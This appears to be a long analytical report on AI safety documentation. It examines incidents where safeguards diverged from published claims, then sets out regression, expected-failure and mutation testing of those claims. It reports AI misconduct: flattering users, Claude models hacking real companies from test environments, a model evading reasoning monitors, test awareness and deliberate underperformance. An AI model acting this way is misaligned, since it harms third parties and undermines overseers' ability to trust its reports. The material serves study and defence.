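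There is less evidence about the effect of prompts on hosted systems than on open models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models. All three became more likely to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing, so prompts probably shift hosted systems in the same direction as open models, but the samples are too small to show by how much. There is even less evidence about quantization in hosted systems, since neither study tested a model larger than about 7 billion parameters and most hosts do not disclose the precision they use.

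## Cases in which a safeguard and its description parted

Experiments can show what a change does to a safeguard, but not how such changes get into real products, who notices them, or how long companies take to correct them. The best evidence on those questions is a handful of well-documented incidents. Most of the details come from the companies, since only they can see the training records, prompts and logs. The companies also have reputations to protect, so outside evidence is valuable where it exists.

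### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered and agreed with users far more than the old one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

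OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

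Before release, the update generally scored well on offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for about five days.

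The Model Spec sets out how models should behave, so it needed no correction, and OpenAI brought the system back into line with it. But anyone who had read it as a description of ChatGPT's behavior would have been wrong that weekend. OpenAI admits that its release notes contained too little about the update, and it promised to explain known limitations when it announces such updates in future.

### Grok's unpublished instructions

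Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI said the change was unauthorized and violated its internal policies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders could compare them with the chatbot's behavior.

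Less than two months later, that text turned out to be incomplete. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that affected Grok's instructions. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another post in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot of a video and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in a recent flood. What appears to be the same video was on TikTok as early as 2021, and the X account that Grok tagged seems to have had nothing to do with the woman.

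xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that the update had brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and others told it to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8, and that the update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the chatbot. It removed the old code and published its explanation late on July 11.

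The lines that xAI blamed were not in the prompts it had published. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had already looked for the cause in those prompts, and his best guess was an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. If xAI's account is right, that guess was wrong, and he could not have found the real cause in the published prompts. Willison (2025) concluded that xAI should publish new prompts automatically when it deploys them, because its manual process was clearly inadequate.

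The prompt may not fully explain Grok's behavior. Willison quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt edit does not push other companies' models into Nazism, so Grok's underlying safety measures must have been looser. If he is right, which seems plausible, even a complete set of published prompts would have given readers little warning.

xAI handled two smaller problems better the following week. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's. xAI announced both problems and posted the new prompt text on GitHub. The fixes of 2025 did not end Grok's troubles, though. In March 2026, X was again investigating racist posts by the chatbot, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

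### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the most disputed safeguard in Claude Fable 5 before anyone complained about it, but did so on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Users saw a notice that a less capable model would answer when the model's filters flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, but they saw no notice when the filters flagged a request about building frontier language models.

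Two Fortune articles differ on what happened to those requests. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said that Fable would default to a less capable model. The other article, published a day earlier, said that the model still answered, but less effectively (Fortune, 2026). The original card supports the earlier article. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves a passage from the card stating that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Instead, Anthropic would make the answers less useful by methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote.

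The confusion probably arose because Anthropic changed the safeguard. The card's changelog for June 11, two days after release, records a new version that switches to an Opus model. So Fable 5 was originally designed to give degraded answers, and rerouting came later. In the apps, users now see which model is answering. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request and gives a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

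Readers of the card noticed the limit. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the passage "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Ordinary users would have had little chance of detecting the limit from Fable's replies. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and an engineer who got poor advice on a training pipeline would most likely have blamed the model rather than a safeguard. An outside test of Fable's skill at AI research could also have measured the safeguard's effect by mistake.

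Anthropic announced the change on June 10 and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It made four edits in three sections of the card, including removing a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard. The changelog describes these edits clearly, but the revised introduction no longer contains the original wording, so readers who want it have to find it in blogs such as Willison's.

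Two months later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) promised, "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." Outsiders would find that promise hard to check, for the same reason Fable's users would have found the limit hard to detect.

### Test environments that were connected to the internet

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It runs these tests without the cybersecurity safeguards that its released products have, so it depends on the test environment to keep the model away from real systems. In several exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet.

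Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did with that connection:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
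- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the target was real.

The prompt was false because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, not because of a recent change. Neither knew about the misconfiguration. The earliest of these three incidents happened in April 2026, but Anthropic did not look for them until after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and published its findings on July 30. The two victims it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the attacks.

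That search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no others as severe.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because it thought the models believed their targets were simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to. In September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

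The new assessment relied on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, sometimes after editing the evidence available to it. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, but its pre-release audits had not shown that the problem was this severe.

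Another of Anthropic's July claims, that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these attacks, held up better. Anthropic tested it and found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have stopped all three original incidents, and the filters in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two. However, a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

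METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff. None of the other companies' accounts described here came with a similar commitment.

### Corrections to published figures

Some corrections begin with the developer, before any public failure. In September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* reported an answer rate of 0.00 for harmful requests in an internal test, meaning that the model refused practically all of them. The test set contains several thousand requests in six languages, but while testing its next model, xAI discovered that it had been running only the English ones.

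xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed the error that November, 59 days after the Grok 4 Fast card. It gave multilingual answer rates for the new model of 0.07 with reasoning and 0.05 without, and warned readers not to compare these directly with the old figures. Without that warning, Grok 4.1 would have looked much less safe than its predecessor, when the test had simply become harder. Disclosing the error was to xAI's credit, since outsiders had no access to the test set and could hardly have found it.

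The correction was incomplete. xAI did not publish multilingual figures for the older models in the new card, or list every card that the error affected. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also reports a rate of 0.00, and readers can't tell whether that figure covers one language or six. The new 7% average could also hide a serious weakness in one language. If each language supplied a sixth of the requests and all the harmful answers were in one language, the answer rate in that language would be 42%.

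By August 2026, xAI was correcting model cards by editing the published versions. It revised the Grok 4.6 card five days after publication and added a dated changelog listing corrected results for self-harm, dishonesty and hacking tests. The changelog omits the old numbers, so a reader can't tell from it whether the corrections make the model look safer or less safe.

OpenAI's correction to its GPT-5.5 documentation was faster because the company planned it together with the product change. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on April 23, when the model was not yet available through the API. The next day it opened API access and added a description of the API's safeguards to the card, announcing both in a single note at the top of *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). This is the easiest kind of change to document, since a company knows when it is launching a product. The update note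 at the start of the card lists no later revision, although Marshall and colleagues measured a drop in GPT-5.5's biology refusals that summer.

### Comparing the causes

| Case | Cause | Who noticed | Time until the system was fixed | Correction of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes combined | Users and OpenAI | About 5 days | Detailed account on May 2 |
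| Grok, July 2025 | A code update restored old instructions | Users and xAI | 16 hours until xAI disabled it | Explanation about 4 days after the update |
| Grok refusal rates, 2025 | Tests run only in English | xAI | No fault in the system | 59 days after the Grok 4 Fast card |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A deliberate decision to hide a limit | Readers of the system card | About 2 days | Card revised after 2 days |
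| Claude's cyber tests, 2026 | A misconfigured test environment | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 6 months from the earliest known incident | First explanation in July, withdrawn in September |

Only the GPT-4o and Grok incidents began with a change to a working system. The English-only refusal rates were misleading from the day xAI published them, and the prompts in Claude's cyber tests were false whenever the environment was online. A company that rechecks its statements only after changing a system could miss errors like these indefinitely. Fable 5's card was accurate, but the product concealed the limit that the card described.

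In three of the cases, somebody could have found the error by comparing two existing records. xAI had one set of prompts in use and another on GitHub. Anthropic's test prompt described a network that Irregular had configured differently. xAI's test set covered six languages, but its evaluation settings selected one. The GPT-4o failure was harder to prevent, because OpenAI first needed a test for a behavior it was not measuring at release.

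### Failures that nobody sees

Known incidents are a poor guide to how often safeguards and their descriptions diverge, because people mostly hear about failures that users can see. Grok posted its insults in public. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and many of them could recognize flattery. xAI and OpenAI both acted within days. Claude's attacks during testing went unnoticed for months, even by the victims Anthropic reached, and were found only because another company's disclosure prompted a search.

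The table therefore probably understates how long corrections usually take. A safeguard that stops working in one language or lets through slightly more dangerous biology requests may never cause a public scandal, and a developer that doesn't look for the fault has nothing to disclose. Companies that search their records and publish the results can also look worse than companies that do neither. Anthropic accounts for two of the five cases in the table partly because it disclosed both itself.

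Outdated warnings are even less likely to become known, because a customer who avoids a product over one has no incident to report. None of these cases involves a stated limitation that stayed in a document after the developer had fixed the problem, though such warnings may also be rare.

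## Regression testing of published claims

Several of these errors lasted because nobody regularly checked the published statement against the system. Regression testing, a routine part of software development, is one way to make such checks. An AI developer can apply it to a safety document by attaching a test to each sentence that describes how a safeguard behaves.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) made an early case for regression testing of language models that customers use through an API. Its case study, on detecting toxic text, illustrates how a provider's update can make an application perform worse. The paper also argues that ordinary regression tests would need fundamental changes, because correct answers are harder to define for a language model, small edits to a prompt can change the result, and the same prompt can produce different replies.

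### From a sentence to a test

The developer gives the published sentence an identifier and records which requests test the sentence, under which settings, and what result would contradict it. This record lets people find the test to revise when they edit the sentence, and the sentence to check when the test fails.

The table shows how this might work for the invented chemistry filter. The new German limitation replaces part of the original card's statement that nobody had tested other languages.

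| | Coverage claim | Stated limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CHEM-EN-1 | CHEM-DE-1 |
| Published sentence | "In English chat, the filter refuses at least 95% of the hazardous chemistry requests on our list." | "In German, it misses more than half of the requests we tried." |
| Requests | 400 in English, list version 1 | 100 from the same list, translated |
| Fixed settings | Filter version, model snapshot, system prompt, temperature, number of tries, grader | The same |
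| Expected result | At least 380 refusals | Fewer than 50 refusals |
| If the result differs | Block the release or change the sentence | Check the result, then correct the card |

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a tool that automates much of this for customer-service and similar agents. One AI model turns a written specification into tests, and another edits the agent's prompt until it passes them. The model that writes the tests may test a behavior only if it can cite the clause that requires it. Applied to a safety document, this rule would expose sentences too vague to test, such as a warning that quality "might vary".

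The settings matter because a refusal rate can depend heavily on them. In the protein-design study described earlier, Weidener and colleagues froze their prompts before testing any model and gave every model the same short system prompt. When they tried four other system prompts on 36 of the requests, refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other companies. A developer that reran a test with a slightly different system prompt could therefore mistake the effect of the prompt for a change in the safeguard.

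The published sentence should also name any setting that customers can change. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which is closest to most usage, and capability tests at the highest. That choice is reasonable, but customers can't infer much about refusals at the highest setting from a rate measured at the lowest.

A regression test for a published claim about a safety measure has to check a property of the model's reply, such as whether it contains dangerous information. Tests of ordinary software often require the output to match exactly, but that won't work here because, according to *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025), a language model never answers the same prompt in exactly the same words.

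A claim about refusing harmful requests also needs a test with harmless ones. In Weidener and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7's extra refusals of harmless requests narrowed the gap between its refusal rates for dangerous and harmless targets by 65%. A test of dangerous requests alone would have missed these refusals.

The developer should rerun the tests after any change to the model, prompt, filter or routing. It should also rerun them on a schedule, because parts of the system may belong to another company, which may change them without notice. The BioTIER reruns found large, unannounced changes in refusal rates.

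When a test fails, the developer can hold back the change or amend the published claim. Amending the claim keeps the document accurate but does nothing for the people the safeguard protects. A company that lowered its figure after every failure would have accurate documents even as its safeguard got steadily worse. Developers should log each amendment with the old figure beside the new one, so that outsiders can see the trend.

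### Tests that are supposed to fail

A stated limitation needs an expected-failure test, which checks the safeguard on something the document says it cannot do and raises an alert if the safeguard succeeds. Programmers use the same method to notice when a later change happens to fix a known bug.

Suppose the chemistry filter refuses 31 of the 100 German requests at release. The sentence on the card is true, and the test raises no alert. After the developer retrains the filter on German text, it refuses 96, and the test raises an alert. Nothing is wrong with the filter, so the release can go ahead, but somebody needs to edit the card before the company in Munich buys a second filter. A result of 52 would be less clear, because the filter would have to refuse about 60 of the 100 requests before the developer could be confident that it now catches more than half of similar German requests.

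Some limitations are easier to test because they don't involve a rate. Anthropic's documentation states that the sandbox in Claude Code does not cover the agent's file-editing tools. A test could switch off other permission checks and have the editing tool write to a folder that the sandbox closes to shell commands. The write should succeed. If a later version blocks it, the warning is out of date.

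An expected-failure test can give the expected result for the wrong reason. If the filter crashes and lets everything through, it will miss the German requests, which matches the limitation stated in the card. The English test would detect the crash, so the developer needs to run the two tests together.

The original card stated that nobody had tested the filter in other languages or in agents. That statement becomes false as soon as someone runs such a test, whatever the result, so the developer can check it only by searching its own records for such tests whenever it reviews the card. A small test would usually be more useful to readers than the disclaimer.

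### The chemistry filter before and after an update

Suppose the filter refuses 384 of the 400 English requests at release, or 96%, instead of the 388 in the earlier example. Whether that supports the claim of "at least 95%" depends on which requests the claim covers. If it covers only the 400 on the list, the claim is true, because 384 is more than the required 380. But most readers want to know how the filter handles hazardous chemistry requests in general, and the 400 are only a sample of those.

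A confidence interval gives a range of underlying refusal rates that are compatible with the sample. The Wilson interval works well for rates near 0% or 100%. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

> center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
>
> margin = z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.96 and n = 400, the center is 95.6% and the margin is 2.0 points, so the interval runs from 93.6% to 97.5%. It includes rates below 95%, so the result doesn't establish the broader claim. The filter would have to refuse at least 389 of the 400 requests to establish it. At a 96% refusal rate, the developer would need a list of about 1,825 requests.

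Even this calculation is too favorable, because it assumes the list is a random sample of the requests people might send. Specialists usually write such lists by hand, and an attacker will choose whichever requests work.

If an update cuts the refusals to 368, or 92%, the interval becomes 88.9% to 94.3%. The whole range is below 95%, so the claim is false in both the narrow and broad senses.

The two intervals overlap slightly, between 93.6% and 94.3%, but the filter may still have changed. Both runs used the same 400 requests, so the developer can compare the verdicts one by one, which is a much more sensitive test than comparing the intervals.

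| | Refused after the update | Answered after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at release | 362 | 22 | 384 |
| Answered at release | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 368 | 32 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the requests whose verdict changed. If the update made no real difference, a changed verdict should be equally likely to go either way, so the 28 changes should split roughly into 14 and 14. Let b be the number newly answered and c the number newly refused. With a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers, the statistic is:

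> χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|22 − 6| − 1)² / 28 = 225 / 28 ≈ 8.0

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and a value of 8.0 or more about 0.5% of the time, so the developer should treat the drop as real.

The imbalance matters more here than the number of changes. The 28 changed verdicts are 7% of the list. Kaya sometimes saw at least that share change in 8-bit copies, but those changes roughly canceled out.

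McNemar's test can also miss a serious problem. If the update had led the filter to answer 22 requests it used to refuse and refuse 22 it used to answer, the overall rate would be the same and the test would detect no change. An attacker would still have 22 new openings, perhaps all on one topic. The developer should therefore read the newly answered requests. If most of them spread the dangerous part over two messages, the filter probably now checks only the latest message. Separate thresholds for the most dangerous topics would also help, though each topic would need enough requests to make its threshold meaningful.

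A company that tests many claims will also get false alarms. If it tests 100 after an update, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about five even if nothing has changed. Rerunning the failed tests with fresh requests would clear most of the false alarms without much delay.

### One pass overstates reliability

So far the example treats each verdict as fixed, but a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully solve this. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models interpret invented words, found that hosted models still varied from run to run at that setting.

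Scores from a single pass can hide a lot of inconsistency. In a test reported in *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents answered each of 226 questions about land-use changes three times. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts of how often each model reached the right conclusion.

| Model | Average for a single pass | Right in all three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% |
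| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% |

The stronger models lose only a few points, while GPT-6 Luna loses more than half its score. These tests measure ability, but the difference is arguably more important for safeguards because an attacker can keep trying. If the chemistry filter had an independent 96% chance of refusing on each try, an attacker who sent the same request ten times would have only a 66% chance of being refused every time (0.96¹⁰). If the filter always refused 384 requests and always answered the other 16, it would score about the same in a single pass, but repeating a request would gain the attacker nothing.

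A published claim should specify how many tries it covers and how the developer combines the results. "Refuses 95% of requests on all ten tries" is a much stronger claim than "refuses 95% of the time". Rehan recommends running each test 10 to 50 times before relying on the agent in production, though the paper's experiments did not include this step.

Replies to the same request tend to resemble one another, so sending 400 requests ten times each provides less information than sending 4,000 different requests. If 96% of the 4,000 replies are refusals, using n = 4,000 in the Wilson formula gives an interval of 95.3% to 96.6%, which would seem to establish the claim of "at least 95%". If every request got the same verdict all ten times, however, the correct interval would be the original one for 400 requests, 93.6% to 97.5%, which includes rates below 95%.

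OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives a similar warning that the confidence intervals for the model's capability tests can be too narrow when a test has few problems. The intervals reflect variation between attempts at the same problems but not all of the variation between problems.

Randomness also causes false alarms. If an unchanged filter had an independent 96% chance of refusing each request, it would still fall below 380 refusals in roughly one run out of eight. The developer can reduce these false alarms by averaging several tries per request, or by publishing a figure further below the measured rate, such as "at least 90%".

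### What developers retest

When OpenAI launches a model, it usually runs the same tests on older models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that the scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly from values published at launch". Rerunning the tests therefore checks old claims as well as new ones. But the notice doesn't identify which launch figures have changed, so someone relying on the GPT-5.2 card would have to compare the two documents to find them.

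OpenAI has also retested models that kept their names. In October 2025, it published safety results for two versions of ChatGPT's default model, from August 15 and October 3. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an update to two existing models, with sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), mental health and other topics. Publishing these results is much better than changing a model silently, because readers can connect the new results to a dated update.

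A failed test does not always stop a release. GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant, but OpenAI released it, reported the decline and promised to investigate. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to its automated grader and the rest to what appeared to be a real regression on some requests about illicit activity. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, in November 2026 OpenAI adjusted how those models refuse high-risk requests after tests found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

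The GPT-5.4 card describes one set of tests as mainly a check for worrying regressions. OpenAI would have investigated further if it had seen "more substantial deterioration" in the most important categories, but the card doesn't specify how large a drop that would be. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of the model, as well as regression tests against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

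When OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025, it planned to publish current results there, outside its system cards. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) said that system cards describe safety at launch, while the hub would share measurements "on an ongoing basis". Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also reported that the page should be regularly updated.

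It is unclear whether OpenAI kept that promise. An unofficial copy of the hub gives May 14, 2025, as its last update, but the copy may be out of date. In October 2025, OpenAI still listed the hub among its transparency measures. By November 2026, it was publishing new safety results on a different site, *Deployment safety*, in separate cards and addenda for each release. These documents give a fuller account of each update, but a customer who wants the current figure for one behavior has to find the latest document that reports it.

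Open-source developers seem to test the components around a model much more than its prompts. In 2025, Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and colleagues examined the tests in 39 agent frameworks and 439 agent applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable components such as tools and workflows, while prompts featured in about 1% of the tests. This is understandable because a tool's output is easier to check than a model's. But editing a prompt can change a refusal rate by several points, and most of these projects would have had no test to detect the change.

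Rehan's experiments suggest that more regression testing of prompts is practical, even for small teams. The tool built four agents three times each, then updated them to match a changed specification. It succeeded in 11 of the 12 original builds and 7 of the 12 updates. After the successful updates, the agents still passed 97% of the tests for behavior that was supposed to stay the same, although the tool had no access to those tests while editing the prompts. Four agents are a small sample, however, and Rehan designed both the tool and the trial.

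### When the grader is wrong

Most large safety tests use an AI model to grade the replies, and the grader's mistakes can look like changes in the safeguard. The chemistry filter passed its release test by four requests, so a grader that misread 1% of the filter's 384 refusals as answers would use up that margin.

OpenAI's system cards contain several such cases. Besides the jailbreak errors, OpenAI found false alarms in a GPT-5.2 test of images related to self-harm. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on two groups of tests that measure whether a monitor can detect misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning. After reviewing samples by hand, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline might come from mismatches between the monitor and the grader. It said it would drop both groups from future cards until it had better versions.

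The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI published the bad scores along with it. Still, dropping a test after a poor result interrupts the record of results when readers most want to follow it. OpenAI could have kept reporting the old tests with a warning until the replacements were ready.

Developers can limit the damage from grading errors by saving the replies. If they later improve the grader, they can run it on both the old and new replies, so they don't mistake a change in the grader for a change in the system. Comparing replies in pairs also reduces the work of human checking. In the chemistry example, a specialist needs to read only 28 pairs to check every changed verdict.

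If reviewers checked only the failures, they would find refusals that the grader had misread as answers but miss dangerous answers that it had misread as refusals. Their corrections could then only improve the score, so they should also read a random sample of the replies that passed.

Some tests don't need an AI grader. Rehan's tests check which tools an agent called and in what order. They also plant recognizable false data, such as a made-up Social Security number, in the material the agent reads. If a simple text search finds the number in a reply, the agent has leaked private information.

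### Tuning to known tests

A developer that tests a filter on the same 400 dangerous requests after every change, and fixes each failure, will eventually get the filter to pass. The developer may not intend to cheat, but a filter tuned to those requests may be no better at recognizing others.

OpenAI acknowledges that its prompt-injection tests come from the same data it used for training, and that the scores therefore do not represent how well a model resists new attacks. GPT-5.2 had already scored close to the maximum on them.

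Hidden tests can reveal failures that visible tests miss. Rehan's tool withheld 30% to 60% of its tests while it edited the prompts. Successful original builds passed 97% of the hidden tests on average, but successful updates passed 78%, even though they had passed all the visible ones. A developer who looked only at the visible tests would have thought the updated agents were complete.

Hidden tests also become less useful over time. Once a developer has studied and fixed a failure, the request that caused it is no longer a fair test of anything new. Rehan recommends moving failed hidden tests into the visible set, which means somebody has to write replacements. OpenAI similarly combined its regression tests of old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra with new rounds of automated attacks. Old jailbreaks can show that a fix has lasted, but evidence about unfixed weaknesses has to come from new attacks.

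Replacing the tests makes it harder to compare results over time. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one based on longer conversations. It also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test, so readers could still compare the three models, but they could not use the new scores to check the jailbreak figures in the older system cards. Running both tests for one release would have let readers relate the old scores to the new ones.

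### Models that recognize tests

A model might also behave better during a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Mowshowitz argues that test results will become more misleading as models become more aware of tests, so similar scores from one release to the next may mean that safety is getting worse. That could be right, but awareness alone doesn't show that a score is inflated, because a model can recognize a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Still, when a model recognizes a test, a developer can't assume that its score carries over to ordinary use.

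One response is to make tests look more like ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the last reply in each. It estimated from these replies that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, and about one in 2,100 would not. A model should have difficulty telling these tests from ordinary use because most of the text comes from real conversations.

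The method detects large changes better than small ones. OpenAI's earlier research found that it could predict whether a type of bad behavior would become much more common. The estimates are not a substitute for a jailbreak test, because they exclude OpenAI's filters and ordinary traffic probably contains few skilled attackers.

This objection is much weaker for some safeguards than for others. A sandbox enforced by the operating system can't distinguish a test from real use, and a small filter that only labels messages has little opportunity to behave strategically. The objection is strongest for claims about a capable model's own conduct.

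Expected-failure tests of a model's abilities are unreliable if the model fails on purpose. Suppose a developer states on a model's card that the model can't complete a dangerous laboratory task, and retries the task after every update. If the model could do the task but deliberately failed, the test would raise no alert and the false claim would stay on the card. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI hadn't shown that the model would do so unprompted, but a developer that publishes such a limitation needs stronger evidence than repeated failures.

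## Mutation adequacy: whether the tests would notice

When every regression test passes, either the safeguards still work or the tests are too weak to detect that they don't. Mutation testing helps a developer find out which. The developer makes a mutant, a copy of the system with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on it. A failed test means the mutant has been detected. If every test passes, the tests would probably also miss the same fault if it arose by accident.

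*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) introduced the method for ordinary computer programs. Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and a mutant gives it only on orders of more than $50. Tests with orders of $20 and $80 pass on both versions. Only an order of exactly $50 reveals the fault, so if all the tests pass on the mutant, the programmer knows to add that one.

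Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If every price is in whole dollars, for instance, "$50 or more" and "more than $49" mean the same thing, and no test could tell the two versions apart. Testers leave these equivalent mutants out of the mutation score:

> mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Tests that detect every other mutant score 100%, which makes them mutation-adequate for that set of mutants.

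### Two assumptions about real faults

A high score is useful only if planted faults have something in common with real ones. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) sets out two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that skilled programmers write correct or nearly correct programs, so real faults are small. The coupling effect is that tests that detect simple faults also detect most complex ones.

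Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, which list combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions that follow. Twenty conditions allow about a million possible inputs. But a table with ten rules has only 200 entries, with at most two mutants each, so 400 well-chosen tests are enough to detect every mutant that behaves differently from the original. Under certain assumptions, those tests also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions, however many of its entries are wrong.

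One of those conditions is that no two rules lead to the same actions. The proof fails without it, as the paper shows with two tables that behave differently. Both tables pass the same eight tests, even though those tests detect every mutant of one of them. A filter with dozens of rules that all end in "refuse" would break this condition, so the proof would not cover it.

The competent programmer hypothesis suits the settings around a model better than the model itself. Some of the incidents described earlier came from small configuration mistakes that a mutant could reproduce. xAI's test ran in one language instead of six, and Anthropic's test environment had internet access that the prompt ruled out. But nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and further training can change all of them at once. The GPT-4o update also gives reason for caution about the coupling effect, because each training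 change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

Studies of ordinary software disagree about how well mutants predict real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarizes the earlier, favorable ones. James Andrews and colleagues found that carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of whether tests would detect real faults, while faults planted by hand could make the tests look worse than they were. René Just and colleagues found that how well tests detected mutants was a better guide to how well they detected real faults than code coverage, the share of a program that the tests run.

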